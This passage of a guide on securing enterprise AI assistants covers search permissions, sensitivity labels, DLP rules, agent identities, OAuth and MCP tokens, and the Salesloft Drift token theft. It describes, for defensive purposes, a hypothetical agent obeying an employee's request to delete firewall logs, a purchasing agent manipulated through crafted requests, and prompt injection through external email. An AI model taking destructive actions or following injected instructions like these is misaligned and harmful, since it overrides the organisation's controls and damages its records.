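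Hiding a site leaves several gaps. It does not apply to OneDrive, where employees keep their own files, and a search started within the site still returns its files. An employee who has a hidden document open in Word can still ask Copilot to summarize it. On a site with more than 500,000 items, the change may not take effect in search and Copilot for over a week.

Until recently, Copilot could also show hidden files that the user had lately worked with. Microsoft (2026) announced in July that it was closing this gap, and later moved the expected completion from July to late September. Administrators who hid sites earlier in the year should test them again. Microsoft's *Restricted SharePoint Search* describes the opposite approach, in which search and Copilot cover only approved sites. Users can still reach files they own or have opened before.

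Hiding too much from Copilot will make its answers worse, because it has less to draw on. Hiding is suitable for a few risky sites for a limited time, and each hidden site should have a deadline for correcting its permissions.

Restricted Content Discovery also covers only Microsoft's own search and Copilot. The invented company's assistant is a different product with its own search index, so the company has to leave the 20 sites out of that index and delete any text already copied from them.

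### Checking permissions when the agent searches

An index is a copy of the documents' text, divided into passages and arranged for fast searching. SharePoint's permissions do not protect this copy, so the search software must either store the permissions alongside the text or check them in SharePoint for each search.

Azure AI Search, Microsoft's service for building search indexes, can store a list of permitted users and groups with each document. When a user runs a query, the service checks the user against these lists and leaves out everything the user may not read. Microsoft says this is faster than fetching more results and removing some afterwards. If the index divides documents into passages, every passage needs its own copy of the list.

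Stored permissions go out of date. Microsoft's *Propagating SharePoint Document Permissions to AI Search and RAG Pipelines* (2026), written by engineers who built such a system for a customer with highly sensitive files, warns that someone who loses access to a document may still see its content until the next update. The customer accepted a limited delay.

According to Microsoft, Azure's SharePoint indexer, which is still in preview, detects changes to permissions set on an individual file but not changes to those it inherits from a site, library or folder. When inherited permissions change, an administrator has to request a fresh copy of them. The hypothetical company corrected 540 documents by changing permissions on three sites. Unless someone requests a fresh copy, its assistant will still find all 600 documents, even though SharePoint would block access to 540 of them.

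Other products have similar delays:

- Microsoft's Copilot connectors copy content from outside systems into its index, and a permission change can take up to 24 hours to appear, according to Microsoft. Permissions used to update only when the connector reread the whole source. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) describes more frequent updates, which have since launched.
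- For the connector to Dynamics 365, a customer database, Microsoft states that partial updates miss permission changes and leave deleted items in the index. A salary list could therefore remain searchable after its owner had deleted it.
- Amazon's Bedrock service works out a user's groups from data it collected earlier, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls*. Removing somebody from a group has no effect on search until Bedrock collects the data again.

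Microsoft's documentation is inconsistent about that last case. One page describes Azure looking up a user's groups when the query arrives, while another lists group membership among the changes that take effect only after an update. A company can check which is correct by removing a test user from a group and repeating a search.

The alternative is to send each query to the source system. Azure can pass a query to SharePoint, which applies its current permissions. Microsoft recommends this for companies that need SharePoint's full permission rules, including those attached to sensitivity labels.

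| | Permissions stored in the index | Query sent to the source |
|---|---|---|
| Delay after a change | Until the next update, or until someone requests one | Only the delay within the source system |
| Cost | Extra work to copy and refresh permissions, but fast searches | A call to the source for every query, and one for each additional source |
| Typical failure | Old permissions keep working, and nobody sees an error | The search fails or returns too little, and the user notices |

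For sensitive files, a failed search is much better than an unnoticed leak. Searches that rely on stored permissions can be made to fail safely in some cases. If Azure AI Search cannot complete its permission check, it returns an error and no partial results, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search (preview)*. This does not help when a stored permission is out of date, because the check succeeds and gives the wrong answer.

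A company can also combine the two methods. The index finds the ten best passages that the user appears to have permission to read, and the software then checks the user's current permissions for those documents in SharePoint before passing anything to the model. This takes at most ten checks per search and catches access revoked since the index was last updated. It also fits Microsoft's advice that each service an agent calls should check authorization again rather than rely on an earlier check.

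### Why the check should come before the ranking

Some search software finds the best matches among all documents and then discards those the user isn't allowed to read. *Protection Is Not One Event*, a 2026 survey of defenses for AI search, reports that in a study by Namboothiri, filtering after the search still exposed unauthorized text in 86.1% of the basic test queries.

*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026) had a better result with the same order, though it tested the stored memories of AI agents rather than company files. With no permission check, forbidden items reached the model in 82% of 100,000 cases. None did when the software checked permissions either before ranking or after searching but before passing text to the model. The position of the later check may explain why the two results differ. Even when that check protects the model, the application has already received text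 that the user is not allowed to read, and a bug or a log file could expose it.

Checking permissions after ranking can also lose useful results. If the software fetches 20 matches and the user isn't allowed to read any of them, the user gets an empty answer, even though the 21st match might have been permitted. This didn't happen in the memory tests because they included too few irrelevant items to fill the 20 places. Checking permissions before ranking avoids the problem, and in those tests it found as many of the relevant, permitted items as checking afterward did.

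The main argument for filtering after the search is speed. *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* (2026) notes that searching one large index and filtering afterwards is faster when a user is allowed to read most of it. For users with narrow access, a separate index for each group avoids searching material they cannot read. A company could therefore keep its HR files in their own index and the staff handbook in a general one.

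Software that infers permissions from a document's content is a poor substitute for either method. The survey describes a confidentiality filter whose recall (the share of relevant cases it caught) fell to 74.35% when users did not name the project they were asking about.

### An index built with an administrator's account

Indexing software must read a company's files to copy them into an index, and many teams give it an administrator's account or a permission covering every site. The index then contains everything, and only the permission filter prevents an employee from seeing all of it. If the invented company built its index this way and forgot the filter, the assistant could show any employee all 2,000 sensitive documents, including the 1,400 whose permissions were always correct.

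A default setting can cause a search service to expose protected documents. Preview versions of Azure AI Search from May and August 2025 returned every document if an application sent a valid service key but did not identify the user. An application with that mistake would have seemed to work normally in a demonstration because it found everything anyone asked for. Microsoft changed the default in November 2025, and the service now withholds protected documents when a request does not identify the user.

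An administrator can create the same exposure by setting a Copilot connector to "Visible to everyone". Microsoft explains that this setting gives the whole organization access to the indexed content. Any employee can then find a ticket that the original system restricts to five people.

The Microsoft engineers avoided company-wide access by using a permission called Sites.Selected, which lets the indexing software read only the sites that an administrator has individually approved. If the invented company leaves the HR site off that list, a missing filter cannot expose the salary files through the assistant, because the index does not contain them. HR staff would have to search their site directly. Whether the assistant searches with the employee's authority or its own is a separate decision, but the filter needs the employee's identity in either case.

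A simple test checks for most of these mistakes. An administrator puts a document containing an unusual phrase on a restricted site, waits for the index to update, and searches for the phrase as an employee without access. The administrator then gives that employee access through a folder, removes that access, and measures how long the document stays in the results.

### Who can read a shared answer

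A permission filter checks the person who asks, but other people may read the answer. Channels in Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat program, can have a shared agent. Only members with a Copilot license can ask it questions, but every member of the channel can see its responses (Office 365 IT Pros, *The Channel Agent Brings AI Interactions to Teams Channels*, 2026).

Suppose the head of HR at the invented company asks the assistant, in a channel with 40 members, whether the pay budget allows another hire. The head of HR has permission to read the salary list, so the assistant uses it and mentions two people's salaries in its reply. The other 39 members can't open the list, but they can now read those two salaries, even though every file permission was correct and the search enforced them all.

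Agents built in SharePoint have a safeguard against this. If some members of a chat lack access to the answer's sources, the agent first shows the answer only to the person who asked, who then decides whether to share it, according to Microsoft's *Share an agent from SharePoint in Teams*. The agent does not answer at all if the chat includes guests or people from outside the company. Microsoft announced an upgrade to these agents for mid-November 2026, so administrators should check that the safeguard still works as described.

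The safeguard relies on the person who asked knowing who is in the channel and noticing what the answer reveals. A stricter rule would let the agent use only documents that every channel member can open. The agent would then answer the head of HR without the salary list, or offer to reply in a private message. In a large channel, this would exclude many useful documents, because the agent couldn't use a document if even one member lacked access. The stricter rule also cannot account for people who join later and read old messages, so answers that draw on restricted files should go privately to the person who asked.

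## Labelling sensitive data and restricting its use

The example company has limited its warehouse site to eight people, but the assistant can still use the closure memo whenever one of them asks a question. File permissions give an assistant working for the operations director the same access as the director. To let the director read the memo but stop the assistant from putting it in emails, the company has to label the memo and set up software that acts on the label.

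### What a label adds to a permission

A sensitivity label, such as "Confidential", is a machine-readable mark on a file or email that other controls can act on. Data loss prevention (DLP) rules detect sensitive data and block or record its use or transfer. A company can use both to let a person open a file but stop an agent from processing it.

Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, describes an analyst who can open a library of board papers because somebody gave a project group access three years ago. The papers are labelled Highly Confidential. When the analyst asks Copilot about the latest quarter, Copilot summarizes them, because the analyst has permission to read them and no rule excludes them. A DLP rule would have kept the papers out of the answer, but the analyst could still have opened them, so the company would also need to remove the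 group's access.

A label, even one named Highly Confidential, has an effect only if it encrypts the file or another control checks for it. An administrator should check both before promising anyone that Copilot cannot read files with that label.

Microsoft's rules for Copilot do not cover the invented company's assistant, but the company can store each document's label with its permissions in the assistant's index and have the search software exclude documents with certain labels.

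### Manual, default and automatic labels

With manual labelling, whoever writes a document chooses its label. Writers know things that software cannot easily detect, for example that an ordinary-looking memo concerns an unannounced closure. But people forget to add labels, and nobody labels the files of colleagues who have left.

A default label goes on every new document in a library. It takes no effort from employees, but it depends on where a file is stored, not what it contains. If the HR library's default is Confidential, the holiday calendar gets the same label as the salary list.

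Default labels also miss files that were already in the library when an administrator set the default and that nobody has changed since. *Auto-Label Policy puts Sensitivity Labels on Files at Rest* (Redmond, 2026) describes a new Microsoft policy that labels these files. Each organization can have only one such policy, covering ten sites, so the invented company could use it on only half of its 20 small project sites at a time.

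Automatic labelling software searches for patterns, such as passport numbers or terms the company has specified, and labels the documents that contain them. Microsoft's software can label 500,000 files a day for each organization, according to Information security and compliance's *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026). It could label the invented company's 100,000 documents in a day, but would need 40 days for a company with 20 million matching files. Before applying a policy, administrators can simulate it on up to 20 million files to see what it would label.

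Redmond (2026), in *Legacy Microsoft Office Files Processed by Auto-Labelling*, reports that Microsoft's automatic labelling now supports the old DOC, XLS and PPT formats, which it skipped until recently. A company that ran automatic labelling before this change should run it again on its older sites.

### How many automatic labels are right

Suppose the invented company's software finds 85% of the 2,000 sensitive documents and wrongly labels 1% of the other 98,000.

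| | Sensitive | Not sensitive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled | 1,700 | 980 | 2,680 |
| Not labelled | 300 | 97,020 | 97,320 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 63% of the labels are correct (1,700 of 2,680), because the 1% error rate applies to the documents that aren't sensitive, and there are 49 times as many of those as sensitive ones. Cutting that error rate to 0.1% would leave 98 wrong labels and make 95% of all labels correct. Finding 95% of the sensitive documents instead of 85% would raise the share of correct labels only to 66%.

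The harm from wrongly labelling a file as sensitive depends on what the label does. If it encrypts the file, 980 mistakes could lock people out of documents they need. If it only keeps the file out of the assistant's answers, employees can still open the file, and the assistant becomes somewhat less useful. Failing to label a sensitive file can let the assistant send a salary list to a customer. So if the label restricts only the assistant, the company should accept more wrong labels to miss fewer sensitive documents.

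Some of the 300 missed documents may be among the 60 still open to all staff. If the software is as likely to miss an exposed document as any other, it misses 15% of those 60. That leaves 9 documents with neither a label nor correct permissions, which would be a good result for two imperfect controls.

But the misses are probably not independent, because the neglect that left the 60 documents open to everyone also makes them less likely to have labels. They are on small project sites that mostly have no owner, so nobody is likely to label them by hand. Many may be too old to have received a default label, and some may be in formats that automatic labelling used to skip. If the software missed half of them, 30 documents would have neither protection.

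The company can check by having someone read a random sample of documents from the 20 sites and count how many of the sensitive ones have labels. Until it has done so, it should keep those sites out of the assistant's index.

### Deleting what nobody needs

Retention rules limit what an agent can leak by setting how long a company keeps each kind of document before deleting it. If 40 of the 60 exposed documents concern finished projects, and the company has no business or legal reason to keep them, deleting them leaves 20. Even if half of the remaining documents have no label, 10 lack both protections instead of 30.

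A retention rule based on a document's age or project also covers sensitive files that the labelling software missed. A rule that deletes only documents with a certain label would leave those files in place.

Tax law, employment law or a lawsuit may require the company to keep some old records, which it can archive instead of deleting. The October edition of Information security and compliance covers file-level archiving for SharePoint, which would let the company archive one old contract without closing the whole site. When the company does delete a file, it also has to delete the copies in the assistant's index and in email attachments.

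### Building and testing a DLP rule

Administrators create Copilot's DLP rules in Purview, Microsoft's data protection service. The main steps, from Microsoft's documentation and Bertram's tutorial, are these:

1. **Choose the labels.** Microsoft's example company, Contoso, has five labels and blocks Copilot from processing files with two of them, Highly Confidential and Personal.
2. **Record a baseline.** Put a test file with one of those labels on a test site. As a user who can open it, ask Copilot a question that only the file answers, and save the response.
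3. **Write the rule.** Create a custom policy that applies to Copilot. Set the condition to "Content contains > Sensitivity labels" and the action to prevent Copilot from processing the content. A rule that looks for sensitive data typed into prompts has to be separate, and so does a policy for outgoing email.
4. **Simulate and then enforce.** Simulation mode shows what the rule would match without blocking anything.
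5. **Repeat the question.** As the same user, confirm that Copilot no longer uses the file and that the user can still open it.

Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a similar test with email. The tester sent a message labelled Confidential about a fictitious Project Bunny, then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but could not disclose the content.

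Employees may think Copilot is broken when it leaves out a file they can open. According to *DLP for Copilot Adds Custom Access Messages* (Redmond, 2026), Copilot tells them that organizational policy excluded some content, and administrators can now add a link to their own explanation. That explanation could include how to report a wrong label, which would help the invented company find its 980 mistakes.

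The rule requires one of Microsoft's more expensive licenses. It now also covers Cowork, Microsoft's agent for long tasks that involve several applications. Bertram compares it with three other controls that can keep a file's content from Copilot:

| Control | Where it works | Side effect |
|---|---|---|
| DLP rule | Copilot and Cowork | None outside those products |
| Encryption without the right to extract text | Wherever the file goes | People cannot copy text from the file |
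| Double Key Encryption | Wherever the file goes, because Microsoft cannot decrypt it alone | The company has to run its own key service |
| Label setting that blocks content analysis | Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook, but not Teams or Copilot Chat | Text prediction, recommended labels and DLP warnings stop working |

Encryption suits a small number of files that no AI product should ever process. It should also keep their text out of the invented company's assistant, since the indexing software could not extract text from encrypted files. For the rest of the 2,000 sensitive documents, a rule that checks labels causes users less trouble than encryption.

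### What a DLP rule can miss

Microsoft says a blocked file can still appear in the citations under Copilot's answer. A title such as "Plan to close the warehouse in June" would then reveal the plan. Companies can use neutral file names, or hide the file's whole site from Copilot with the Restricted Content Discovery setting.

DLP checks the text that users type into a prompt but does not scan the files they upload. An employee could download a sensitive contract, attach it to a question and get the summary that the rule was meant to prevent. Microsoft announced attachment scanning in November 2026, but most of the features it announced then will enter preview in January 2027, according to Information security and compliance's *Microsoft Purview Ignite 2026* (2026).

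The label rule also leaves out calendar invitations and emails sent before 2025. According to Microsoft's documentation, the rule covers files only in SharePoint and OneDrive. A later notice, in itelio's *DLP policies will be able to block Copilot processing of sensitivity‑labeled files*, extends it to Word, Excel and PowerPoint files stored elsewhere, including on the user's own computer.

New DLP rules can take longer to start working than the four hours Microsoft allows for a change to reach Copilot. Redmond (2026), in *Why Some DLP Policies Need Days to Start Working*, found that two new policies took days, although Purview showed that they had finished synchronizing. Neither policy was the label rule, but the delay is a good reason to check that rule with a test question rather than rely on the status in Purview. A company that introduces Copilot and its DLP rule on the same day could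 leave its labelled files unprotected for most of a week.

One of Microsoft's policies stops Copilot from processing email from outside the organization. This removes one way for a stranger's instructions to reach Copilot, so it helps protect against prompt injection as well as data leaks. The policy is off by default, and Microsoft expects general release in early 2027, according to itelio's *DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*. A similar rule would not suit the invented company's assistant, which has to read customers' emails to answer them.

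### The planned control for unlabelled files

A rule based on labels cannot act on the 300 sensitive documents that have none. Microsoft plans a DLP control that would keep unlabelled sensitive files and emails out of Cowork's answers. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026), published on 3 December, gives January 2027 as the estimated date for the preview and the general release.

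That date may change. Microsoft moved the dates of 31 planned Microsoft 365 features in the week before 23 November, including some in Purview, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft 365 Roadmap Watch, 23 November 2026* (2026). A company that wants to give Cowork access to sensitive sites should wait until the control is available and has passed the company's tests.

The control will cover only files that Microsoft's software has already classified as sensitive. It should help where the software classified a file but no policy labelled it. It will probably do less for the invented company's 300 documents, because the software's scan for sensitive content missed them. It also would not cover old files that the software has never scanned. Microsoft sells a separate service that classifies older SharePoint files, as Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Purview DLP Blocks Sharing Files with Specific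 Domains or Users* notes.

### Labels on files that Copilot creates

If an assistant copies sensitive text into a new file without a label, the DLP rule would protect the original but not the copy. Since a release on 1 July 2026, files that Microsoft 365 Copilot generates inherit the highest label among the sources it used. If nine sources are Internal and one is Highly Confidential, the new file is Highly Confidential. Copilot in Word has labelled drafts this way since early 2024.

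In *Copilot Created the Document*, Kusenberg (2026) had Copilot turn a Highly Confidential conversation, which used invented material about a company acquisition, into a Word report. The report had the right label when Kusenberg opened it. Copilot had stated in the chat that the report kept its classification, but Kusenberg points out that this was only text written by the model, so the evidence was the label shown in Word. When Copilot cannot apply a label, it notifies the user, who should choose one before sharing the file.

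Inheritance also spreads labelling mistakes. If Copilot writes a report from one of the 300 unlabelled documents, the report inherits no label from it. If 1% of harmless documents are wrongly labelled and the errors are random, a report based on 20 of them has about an 18% chance (1 − 0.99²⁰) of inheriting a wrong label. People who regularly find Confidential on harmless reports may start removing the label without checking.

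Label inheritance takes effect when Copilot creates a file. Keeping a label attached to text as an agent passes the text between tools requires different software.

### How Copilot came to summarize labelled email

In early 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails labelled Confidential for some customers who had a DLP rule to prevent it. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, according to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros. Microsoft's advisory of 3 February (CW1226324) attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot use messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Messages in the inbox appear to have been unaffected. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February.

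Microsoft later told Windows Report that it had deployed the fix worldwide for enterprise customers (*Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*). It did not disclose how many organizations the fault affected. A notice about the fault appeared on a support site for health service staff in England, but the NHS told BBC News that the fault had not exposed patient information, according to TahawulTech.

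Microsoft stressed that nobody saw information they were not already authorized to see. This limited the harm, because users had written the affected messages themselves. But customers had set up the rule to control what Copilot processed, and it failed for these two folders. With an agent that can also send email, the same fault could put text from a confidential draft into a message to someone else.

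The fault would have been easy to find, since sending a confidential email normally leaves a copy in Sent Items, but a company that tested its rule only with a SharePoint file would have missed it. Companies should keep a labelled test item in each place the agent can read, including Sent Items and Drafts, and repeat the test question regularly, because a software update can break a working rule.

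## Giving agents identities and short-lived credentials

File permissions and labels work only if the software that checks them can identify who is making the request. When the invented company's assistant opens a document, that software checks a credential, which may belong to the employee, the assistant, or an account that several programs share. The choice of credential affects what the assistant can reach and what an investigator can find out later.

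### Three ways to give an agent access

The assistant currently acts with the permissions of whichever employee is asking. This is easy to set up because those permissions already exist, but the assistant gets all of them for every task, and the log records its emails as the employee's. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 article from the US standards institute, warns that an agent running in a user's local account can impersonate that user. The company may then be unable to prove who did what. Employees who give an agent their password create the same problem.

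A company can instead give the agent its own identity, with a role that defines what it is allowed to do. The agent's actions then appear in the log under that identity. But the role stays the same no matter who is asking, so the agent might open documents for an employee who has no right to see them.

Some companies connect several agents through one service account, an account meant for programs. That account must have every permission that any of the agents needs. If five agents each need a different 2,000 documents, each agent can open all 10,000.

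| | User's authority | Agent's own identity | Shared service account |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the agent reach? | Everything the user can | Everything in the agent's role, whoever asks | Everything that any agent on the account needs |
| Whose name is in the log? | The user's | The agent's | The account's, so nobody can tell which agent acted |
| What happens when the user leaves? | Access ends once the company closes the user's account and cancels its tokens | The agent keeps working, and may need a new owner | Nothing changes, and a leaver who copied the password can still use it |

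Closing a former employee's account also stops any agent that uses it. If that agent produces a weekly report, colleagues have a reason to keep the account open. The Varonis figures on former employees' accounts suggest that companies cannot assume access ends on the last day of employment.

Access is hardest to revoke when agents share an account. Microsoft warns that sharing secrets between agents makes revocation slow and incomplete, because the company has to replace the secret in every agent that uses it.

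NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and tying them to the user or system that operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also advise giving every agent unique keys or certificates. If the invented company did this, the log entry for the delivery email would record both the assistant and the account manager it was acting for. The company could also disable the assistant without locking anyone out of their own account.

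### How a program becomes a confused deputy

An agent with its own identity can do things that the person instructing it cannot, which creates the risk of a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Hardy calls the story "nearly true", with inessential details changed.

Tymshare's customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked the compiler's permissions, which covered that file, and let it overwrite the billing records.

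The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to specify which it was using. Tymshare could have blocked the billing file's name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and some people had a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare tried adding a command for choosing between the two authorities, but some programs needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorize its use. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file but would have none to give for the billing file.

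The six agencies apply the same idea to their hypothetical purchasing agent, which an attacker exploits through a low-risk tool. The attacker sends the agent carefully written requests, and the agent uses its broad access to do things an ordinary user could not. The payment system records these actions under the agent's trusted identity, so the logs look legitimate and the organization takes longer to notice the attack.

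In another of the agencies' examples, an agent installs security patches and can write to every file on the company's devices. A malicious employee outside the IT team asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it to.

Checking the employee's permissions would have protected the firewall logs. It might not have stopped the payments if the compromised tool had acted while a finance manager was using the agent, because that manager may well have authority to approve them. The company also needs to limit the agent to the task the manager requested.

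### Limiting access to what user, role and task all allow

An agent should be able to do only what the user, the agent's role and the current task all permit:

**Effective authority = user's permissions ∩ agent's role ∩ task's limits**

The symbol ∩ means intersection, or what the sets have in common. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) explain in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* why neither the user's permissions nor the company's settings are enough alone. A user may ask for something that company policy prohibits, and a company may offer tools that some users aren't allowed to use. They add that each action should stay within what the user delegated.

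At the invented company, the account manager can open 40,000 documents. The assistant's new role covers 8,000, and the account manager can open 5,000 of those. The question about the late delivery concerns one customer's order folder, which contains 25 of those 5,000.

| What the software checks | Documents the assistant can open |
|---|---|
| User's permissions only | 40,000 |
| Agent's role only | 8,000 |
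| User or role, whichever allows it | 43,000 |
| User and role | 5,000 |
| User, role and task | 25 |

The assistant could open 3,000 documents that the account manager cannot if it used the role alone, which would make it a confused deputy. The worst option is to let it use whichever authority works, as Tymshare's compiler did. It could then open 40,000 + 8,000 − 5,000 = 43,000 documents, more than either authority allows alone.

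The full rule lets the assistant read only 25 of the account manager's 40,000 documents for this task. It also limits the damage from permission mistakes. If somebody accidentally opened another 10,000 documents to all staff, the assistant could still read only 25. It could not read the closure memo unless somebody had saved it in the order folder.

The software has to set the task's limits before the assistant reads anything a stranger could have written. If the model could widen those limits later, a prompt injection could too. One simple way to set them is to have the account manager choose the customer from a list, so ordinary software can look up the folder.

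These limits can also make the assistant less useful. If a carrier's report outside the folder explains the delay, the assistant will not find it. It should then tell the account manager that it needs another folder, which the software can add if the user and the role both have access to it.

### Following one delegated token

OAuth is a family of standards that lets a program act for a user without having the user's password. The program receives an access token, which carries a list of permissions called scopes. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), in the revision of 28 July, explains how agents should use OAuth with connectors. For the invented company's file connector, it would work like this:

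1. The assistant's software calls the connector without a token. The connector refuses the request, and its reply gives the scope required (permission to read files) and the location of a description that identifies the authorization server, which issues tokens.
2. The software opens that server's consent page in the account manager's browser. The request identifies the connector and the scope, and the account manager agrees to it.
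3. The authorization server returns a code, which the software trades for an access token. The software also has to present a secret that it created earlier, so someone who intercepts the code cannot use it.
4. The software sends the token with every request. The connector has to confirm that the authorization server issued the token for this connector, and reject it otherwise.
5. The connector needs a document from SharePoint, so it obtains a separate token for SharePoint.
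6. The access token expires. The software may have a refresh token, a second credential that it can trade for a new access token without asking the account manager again.

Step 5 follows from the rule in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) that a connector must not pass on the token it received from the agent. If SharePoint accepted tokens meant for the connector, anyone who stole one could use it to access SharePoint directly, bypassing the connector's checks. An untrustworthy connector could also use an employee's token at other services.

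The separate token should still carry the account manager's identity. If the connector used its own broad access to SharePoint, it could become a confused deputy. Another OAuth standard, Token Exchange, lets the connector present the user's token to an authorization server and receive a narrower one for SharePoint. The new token can identify both the account manager and the assistant acting for them. Infosys' *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture* lists token exchange as one way to delegate access to agents. The MCP specification does not include Token Exchange among the standards it builds on, so a company has to check whether its authorization server and connectors support it.

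MCP's rules leave several other gaps for the company to close:

- Authorization is optional in MCP, so a connector can follow the protocol and accept requests without any token.
- The check in step 4 works as intended only if the authorization server can tie a token to one connector.
- If a connector does not specify which scopes a request needs, the agent's software asks for every scope on the connector's published list. MCP intends this list to cover only basic functions, but a developer can put everything on it.
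- Connectors that run on the user's own computer and communicate directly with the agent's software do not follow these steps. They should take credentials from their environment, which often means the computer's variables. The coding assistant in the November 2026 case exposed live passwords from the same place.

A scope can also be too broad for the task. Permission to read files might cover all 40,000 documents that the account manager can open, when the assistant needs only 25. NIST points to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that can describe permissions in more detail. Without it, the connector or the search software has to enforce the folder limit.

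A stolen access token works only until it expires, so MCP recommends short lifetimes but does not set a maximum. A thief who also has the refresh token can keep getting new access tokens. For programs that cannot reliably keep a secret, such as desktop programs, MCP therefore requires the authorization server to replace the refresh token each time the program uses it.

NIST recommends Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP) to make stolen tokens harder to use. With this OAuth extension, a program must prove that it has a private key when it presents a token. A thief who copied the token from a log file could not use it without the key. DPoP would not help if the thief controlled the computer where the program keeps the key.

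### The theft of Salesloft Drift's tokens

In August 2025, attackers used stolen OAuth tokens to take data from many companies. The tokens belonged to Drift, an AI chat agent that the sales software company Salesloft makes for company websites. Drift's customers had connected it to other services, including Salesforce, where many of them kept customer records.

Google's security researchers found that the attackers exported large amounts of data from Salesforce from 8 August until at least 18 August, then searched it for passwords and access keys to other services (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*). Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might have been affected. Google did not confirm that all of them lost data, so this is an upper estimate.

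The attackers had been inside Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a summary by the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte of what Salesloft confirmed. If they took the tokens during that period, the tokens still worked more than five weeks later. Salesloft and Salesforce canceled all of Drift's active tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the first known theft of data.

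An access token that expired after an hour would have stopped working long before then. But the attackers had refresh tokens too, so Salesloft would also have needed to limit how long those lasted or tie them to a key the attackers did not have.

The tokens also gave broad access. The attackers could query user accounts, sales opportunities and support cases, and they requested up to 10,000 cases in a single query. A website chat agent may need to look up one visitor's record, but it probably doesn't need to download thousands of support cases.

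The stolen tokens for Drift's email connection did less damage. On 9 August, the attackers used them to read email from what Google called "a very small number" of Google Workspace accounts. The tokens worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the attackers could not reach a customer's other mailboxes.

The attackers needed only the chat agent's credentials and did not have to trick the agent itself. In Salesforce, their queries would have appeared under the same connection account as Drift's normal work. Google therefore advised customers to search the logs for the attackers' network addresses and software names. Customers also had little reason to look at first. On 20 August, Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention stolen tokens in its notice, according to Krebs on Security (2025). Google issued a public warning six days later.

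### Adding access for a single job

Narrow permissions are easier to maintain if an agent can get more when a job requires it. For example, the invented company's legal director might ask the assistant to correct an address in 12 contract templates that its role only allows it to read. Permanent edit permission would let the assistant make the correction, but it would also apply to every later task.

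Microsoft recommends keeping the agent's identity the same and adding the extra permission for a limited time, then automatically returning the agent to its usual access. If the agent edits templates ten times a year for 15 minutes each time, it would have the permission for 2.5 hours a year instead of 8,760.

An agent can do a lot in 15 minutes, so the extra permission should cover only the 12 templates and end as soon as the assistant finishes, even if time remains. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend preventing agents from changing their own privileges. At the invented company, ordinary software could grant the permission after checking that the legal director is allowed to edit the templates.

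The service has to check the permission on every request, or the permission's expiry will have no effect. In another of the agencies' examples, an agent that handles support tickets relies on permission decisions saved when it started. An attacker who compromises its scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check each time.

MCP's method for adding permissions can make it harder to return an agent to its normal access. When a token lacks a scope the agent needs, the agent's software should request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. This avoids interrupting other work, but permissions accumulate over a long session. A company can counter this by starting each task with a new token that has only the usual scopes, and by making tokens with extra permissions expire quickly.

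### When a chain of agents drops the user's identity

When one agent passes work to another, the user's identity may not be passed along. Suppose the account manager's assistant asks a reporting agent to summarize the customer's delivery history, but identifies only itself. If the reporting agent has the same role, with access to 8,000 documents, it can use all of them, including the 3,000 that the account manager cannot open. Passing on the account manager's identity would reduce this to 5,000, and passing on the task's limits would reduce it to 25.

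The company also could not trace the work, because the file store's log would identify the reporting agent but not the person who wanted the summary. If the company suspended the account manager, it could not easily find and stop the work other agents were still doing for that person. The six agencies describe a similar problem when planning, retrieval and execution agents jointly approve a payment. Each agent has only part of the record, so an investigator may not be able to tell which one caused a mistake.

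Surapani and colleagues argue that permissions should only shrink as agents pass work along, that a company should be able to trace every important action to a person, and that this person should be able to challenge the action afterwards. After reviewing 89 sources, they conclude that few documented deployments reliably do all of this from start to finish.

Companies can still do a lot with existing tools. The six agencies recommend recording each time one agent delegates authority to another and giving every delegation an expiry time. The file store can also check the user's permissions itself, but only if the request includes the user's identity. Without that identity, the store should not return restricted documents.

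Standards for carrying the user's identity through a whole chain are less mature. NIST describes Transaction Tokens, an emerging specification that would pass along details of who authorized what and help ensure that permissions shrink at each step.

NIST's work on agent identity is also at an early stage. It began in February, when Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, how organizations should identify agents and issue and revoke their keys. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the listing for a 10 November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The listing describes a project to demonstrate agent identity in practice as still planned. A second article in NIST's series, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth,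 2026), appeared on 27 October.

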